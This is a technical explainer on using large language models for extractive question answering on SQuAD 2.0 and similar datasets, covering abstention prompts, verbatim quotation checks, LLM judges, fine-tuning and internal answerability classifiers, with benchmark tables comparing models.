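| Mean token F1 of returned spans | Answerable and answered | Wrong spans and wrong boundaries |
| Share of returned answers that omit required information | Answerable and answered | Partial answers |
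| Precision and recall over items, and share of complete lists | List questions that the system answered | Extra and missing items |
| Overall F1, with the share of unanswerable questions | All | Comparison with published scores |

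## Using large language models to extract spans

A large language model writes its answer token by token, whereas a BERT-style reader chooses a start and an end in the passage and must return exactly one span. A developer can therefore prompt the language model to copy one span, copy several, or reply that there is no answer, without adding an output layer or doing any training. However, the answer is no longer guaranteed to come from the passage, because the model can reword the text or answer from what it learned in training.

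A language model asked for the name of the 1937 treaty could reply "International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling", which is the treaty's real name. But the reply is still a false answer, because the paragraph about the Endangered Species Act does not contain that name.

### Telling the model that it may abstain

Some models answer nearly every question unless the prompt gives them the option to abstain. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters with two prompts. One prompt only asked for an answer, while the other also told the model what to reply if the question was unanswerable. The table gives F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, which combines precision (the share of abstentions that were correct) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained).

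| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, plain prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Flan-T5, with the hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2, plain prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Flan-UL2, with the hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| OPT-IML, plain prompt | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| OPT-IML, with the hint | 85.4 | 85.3 | 54.1 |

The hint lowered token F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average, so the models also abstained more when they should have answered. Worked examples had less predictable effects. Adding two answerable ones to the plain prompt raised Flan-UL2's score on SQuAD 2.0 to 67.7 but lowered OPT-IML's to 10.0.

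Developers can also let software write the prompt. In a pilot before their main test on SQuAD 2.0, Sekharan and colleagues compared three human-written prompts with others produced by automatic optimisers, and kept the one with the highest exact match (EM) score. Choosing a prompt by its overall score carries the same risk as choosing a threshold that way.

### Structured output and checking the quotation

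Many systems require the model to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. Sekharan and colleagues used two fields, one for the question's identifier and one for the answer, with an empty list meaning "no answer". All 50,000 replies from the five untuned models were in the right format.

The developer still has to decide how to score odd replies. Sinha and McDonald used a separate field for answerability in their radiology test. If a reply was marked "answerable" but contained no span, they counted it as an answer. Sekharan and colleagues recorded abstentions before cleaning up the text, so the clean-up could not turn an answer into an abstention.

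A model can follow a fixed output format and still copy the text inaccurately. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) measured how often models' quotations from parents appeared word for word in the transcript. The rate was 95.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4, though ignoring punctuation differences raised GPT-5.4's rate to 59.4%. The test used only ten transcripts, and the prompt asked for the parent's own words without demanding an exact copy, so a stricter prompt might have closed much of the gap.

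Software can check every quotation cheaply:

1. Convert the quotation and the passage to the same character encoding and spacing, keeping a record of each character's original position.
2. Search for the quotation in the passage. If it is there, show the user the characters from the original passage rather than the model's version.
3. If it occurs more than once, use the surrounding sentence to decide which occurrence the model meant.
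4. If it does not occur, ask the model again or abstain. Accepting near matches automatically is risky, because "covered" is a near match for "not covered".

A second language model is a poor substitute for a string search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect legal citations that pointed to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of them. Most of these citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page, so a string search would have found the error.

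The search checks only whether the words appear in the source, not whether they answer the question, so "Bald Eagle Protection Act" would pass. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) likewise reports the share of quotations found in the source separately from the accuracy of the extracted concepts.

In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models wrote clinical claims and supported them with quotations. A judge model found that 99.7% of the Claude Opus 5 quotations that had passed a verbatim check supported the claim by a lenient standard, but only 37.8% did by a strict one. The strict rate fell from 59.3% for claims of under 25 words to 28.1% for those of 35 words or more, probably because a long claim contains several facts and the quotation covers only some of them. GPT-5-mini had a higher strict rate, 79.0%, and more of its claims were short.

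Finding the right document is also easier than finding the right words in it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a Qwen model in one setting scored 58.1 F1 for citing the right documents and 6.2 for quoting the right spans.

### SAGE-QA: 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0

In November 2026, Sekharan and colleagues published a test of five language models on the same 10,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set, 4,990 answerable and 5,010 unanswerable. They gave the models no worked examples. The researchers then fine-tuned the three open models, whose weights anyone can download, and tested them again.

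| Model | False-answer rate | Answerable questions without an exact match | Over-abstention rate | Overall EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 21.1% | 3.3% | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 15.4% | 3.4% | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 28.3% | 2.4% | 71.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 27.7% | 2.2% | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 35.2% | 2.1% | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 5.4% | 6.1% | Not given | 94.2 |
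| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 6.0% | 19.1% | Not given | 87.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 11.9% | 6.2% | Not given | 90.9 |

None of the untuned models abstained on more than 3.4% of the answerable questions, so they differed mainly in how often they gave false answers and how closely their spans matched the references.

Gemini had a slightly higher EM than Claude because it matched the reference on 283 more answerable questions, which outweighed its 138 additional false answers. Claude would score higher if each false answer were penalized by more than about 1.05 points, in addition to the point it fails to earn.

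Many of the answers that failed exact match were good ones. One question asked for an example of a problem that a particular answer about the travelling salesman does not help to solve. The references include "round trip through all sites in Milan". By exact match, "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" scores 0, although it is correct. (It would also fail a verbatim check, because the model reworded the passage.)

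Sekharan and colleagues therefore had another model, gpt-6-luna, compare the unmatched answers with the references. It rated 35% of Claude's 888 unmatched answers and 41% of Gemini's 599 as equivalent or nearly so. It rated another 56% and 46%, respectively, as overlapping substantially with the reference but omitting or adding something meaningful. Giving partial credit on this scale reversed the ranking, with 92.8 for Claude and 91.7 for Gemini. The overlap category includes both answers that are too short and answers that are too long, so it does not give a rate of partial answers.

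When the judge was given the question and the passage instead of the references, it accepted 95% and 94% of the same answers as supported and complete. If those judgments were correct, most of the differences in wording would not have mattered to a user.

A newer model does not necessarily give fewer false answers. In Sinha and McDonald's radiology test, Claude Opus 5 answered 16.2% of the unanswerable questions, and the older, smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 11.7%. The difference could be due to chance.

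### Unsupported answers or wrong labels?

The same judge read the false answers, also without seeing SQuAD 2.0's label. It accepted 385 of Claude's 426 and 517 of Gemini's 564, over 90% of each. These are 7.7% and 10.3% of the 5,010 questions labeled unanswerable. The SQuAD 2.0 paper estimated that 7% of the questions with this label do have answers.

The figures are close enough to suggest that the two models mostly found correct answers to mislabelled questions. Claude's rate of false answers is 0.9% (41 of the remaining 4,625 questions) and Gemini's is 1.0% if every verdict was right, but the rates remain at the original 8.5% and 11.3% if every label was right.

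Similar percentages don't show that the same questions are involved, and the 7% is only a rough estimate. Claude answered only 426 of the unanswerable questions, so it must have abstained on at least 91 for which the judge accepted Gemini's answer. For each of those, either Claude missed a supported answer or the judge accepted an unsupported one.

A single judge's verdicts can't establish whether the answers were supported or the judge was too lenient. The judge accepted nearly all the false answers and nearly all the unmatched answers to answerable questions, and nobody tested it on answers that people had confirmed to be unsupported. Using a judge that wrote none of the answers prevents it from favouring its own, but two language models can still be misled by the same plausible answer. In the legal citation test, models often accepted a page because it was on the same topic as the claim.

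Lavi and colleagues got a different result in a similar setting. They read 25 SQuAD 2.0 questions that were labeled unanswerable but that their detector had classified as answerable, and attributed only three of the errors to wrong labels. Their detector used smaller models, which probably made more real mistakes, so wrong labels would explain a smaller share of its errors. To settle this for Claude and Gemini, several people would have to judge a random sample of the disputed questions from the passage alone, before seeing either model's answer.

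### What fine-tuning changes

Sekharan and colleagues fine-tuned the open models on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 training questions, half of them unanswerable. They used LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One pass through the data raised EM by 21 to 34 points.

Of the two fine-tuned Llama models, the smaller matched the reference on 4,681 answerable questions and the larger on 4,684, but the larger correctly abstained on 327 more unanswerable questions. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, was evidently big enough to learn where SQuAD's annotators put span boundaries, while extra size helped in deciding when to abstain.

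The best EM, 94.2, is higher than the leaderboard's top system (90.9) and the human score (86.8). However, those two scores come from the hidden test set, while the new scores come from public questions that the base models may have seen in training. The larger Llama's false-answer rate of 5.4% is also below the estimated 7% rate of wrong labels, so it may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

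High SQuAD scores may also depend on familiar text. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested eight small open models on Wikipedia passages that editors had since revised. They measured how similar each revised passage was to the version in the model's training data. On SQuAD 2.0, accuracy fell by about 8 points on average for every 0.1 drop in similarity, while people's accuracy showed no consistent decline. The researchers excluded questions that a model could answer without the passage, so simple recall of the answers doesn't explain the result.

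Fine-tuning can also teach a model to copy. In the study of parent-teacher interviews, it raised the same base model's share of verbatim quotations from 25.0% to 81.0%. Teaching models to abstain in general use has been harder. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. Mistral 3 abstained more often but gave fewer correct answers, and the fine-tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

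### Answerability inside the model

A model's internal state may indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. For each model, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether a question was answerable, using 800 last-layer vectors taken as the model produced its first token. For Flan-T5 with the plain prompt, the classifier scored 89.9 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 37.3 for the model's replies. A classifier using first-layer vectors, which do not yet reflect the rest of the text, scored 40.1.

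They also tested whether the model uses this information. When they removed it from Flan-UL2's vectors, the F1 for detecting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. EM on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the removal somewhat affected more than the detection of unanswerable questions.

Lavi and colleagues used a simpler signal. They averaged a model's internal vectors for unanswerable questions, did the same for answerable ones, and subtracted:

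v = mean vector (unanswerable) − mean vector (answerable)

A new question with the vector h then gets the score

score = (h · v) / length of v

Suppose the vectors have two entries and the means are (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then v is (2, 0), and a question with the vector (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. With a threshold of 2, the system abstains.

Each layer and token position gives a different v. The researchers kept the v that, when added to the model's vectors, most increased the probability of a reply starting with the first token of "unanswerable". On the dataset it came from, this v detected 82% to 84% of unanswerable questions, slightly fewer than a trained classifier. On other datasets, its detection rate fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for the classifier.

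Adding v to the vectors does not help a model distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. The signal is more useful when compared against a threshold than when used to change the model's behaviour.

Even a good detector may not improve the full system. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* used internal classifiers to decide whether to keep or discard each of a model's answers to SQuAD 2.0 questions. Classifiers trained on unanswerable questions with their passages scored 1.9 to 4.0 F1 points higher than those trained without the passages, but they also kept more false answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the study could not establish that filtering with the better classifier improved on leaving the answers unfiltered.

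Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, separated whether a question is answerable from whether the answer is correct. Five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions without passages, and Wagner trained classifiers on two kinds of input, the model's confidence in the words it had written and its internal vectors. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models.

| Input | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
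|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the output | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal vectors | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence helped to predict whether an answer was right but did little to predict whether the question was answerable. The internal classifier's result is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. On questions from Reddit users, some of which had false premises, the wording-only classifier fell to 0.59 and the internal classifier reached only 0.69 to 0.73. Output confidence scored lower than both, at 0.50 to 0.58.

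Wagner's system sets one threshold for answerability and another for confidence in the answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it kept 75% of the correct answers while meeting separate limits on both kinds of error, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. The limit on wrong answers was a loose 50%, and none of the questions came with a passage, so the figures may not apply to extraction. The method also requires the model's internal vectors, which developers usually can't access when they use a commercial model through an online service.

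### Answering from inadequate text

Developers without access to a model's internals can still judge the passage before accepting an answer. Joren and colleagues call a context *sufficient* if it contains enough information to support some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

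This test needs no reference answer, so a system can run it on live questions. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched the labels on 81%.

Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some questions offered only two choices, and for others the model supplied a missing fact from memory. Such responses count as false answers in extraction, though a general assistant might deserve credit for them.

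Retrieved text also made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without retrieved text to 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that change is desirable, since the text contained the answers to some questions, but the models often gave wrong answers when the text lacked the answer.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how search affects nine models' responses to questions that no search could answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on comparable answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention fell from 53.6% to 47.7%, based on the individual models' scores (the paper gives the first average as 54.7%). One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of that fall. Without it, the average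 fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, so the harm to most models was slight.

For general question answering, Joren and colleagues decided when to abstain by combining the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence, rather than using the simpler policy of abstaining whenever the context looks insufficient. This raised accuracy among the answered questions by up to about 10 percentage points, although the label added no benefit for one of the models on MuSiQue. An extraction system has more reason to use the simpler policy, since it should not return answers from memory. It also needs the verbatim check, because the model can still choose the wrong span or invent one when the passage is sufficient.

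### Language models and trained readers compared

Trained readers still compare well with large language models on false answers when the questions resemble their training data. In 2020, an ALBERT reader with a tuned threshold answered 8.6% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, almost the same rate as Claude Opus 4.6 six years later. But ALBERT had trained on that dataset, and earlier tests showed that such readers can do badly on simpler questions of another kind. A prompted language model is easier to move to a new subject because it needs no training set, although the false answers on radiology reports show that it needs testing there too.

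Recski and colleagues directly compared precision, completeness and speed in their test on research papers. In the table, a broad prompt is one that encouraged the model to select more text.

| Extractor | Word precision | Word recall | Reference spans at least 80% covered | Seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 150 million parameters | 65.4 | 45.4 | 37% | 0.47 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 35% | 1.04 |
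| Mistral Small | 40.4 | 56.0 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small, broad prompt | 34.2 | 73.0 | 65% | 1.07 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, broad prompt | 39.4 | 57.4 | 51% | 1.20 |

The trained extractor returned less irrelevant text, but Mistral with the broad prompt missed much less of the evidence. Of the 100 excerpts, 53 contained nothing relevant. The trained extractor returned nothing for 60 excerpts. Mistral returned nothing for 35, so it must have returned text for at least 18 of the excerpts that contained nothing relevant. The trained extractor may suit a system that shows its output directly to users, and Mistral may suit one that passes the evidence to a person for review.

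The trained extractor's lead in overall F1 is probably somewhat inflated, because its cut-off of 0.2 gave the best result on the same 100 excerpts used for the comparison. Higher cut-offs scored lower. For a fair test, the researchers would need to choose the cut-off on separate data.

Fine-tuning has the clearest advantage on exact span boundaries. The fine-tuned Llama models failed to match a SQuAD reference on about 6% of answerable questions, compared with 15% for Gemini and 21% for Claude. Part of that gap reflects the annotators' preferences, but a developer whose software needs spans in a consistent form can train a model on examples that follow those preferences.

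Labelling examples used to take most of the effort in training a reader, but a language model can now label many of them. Recski and colleagues used Qwen with the broad prompt to mark the evidence in about 21,000 training pairs. The small extractor trained on these labels beat Qwen by about 7 points of F1 and ran on an ordinary processor in less than half the time per excerpt. People still had to label the test excerpts, because a test set labelled by Qwen would have counted Qwen's mistakes as correct.
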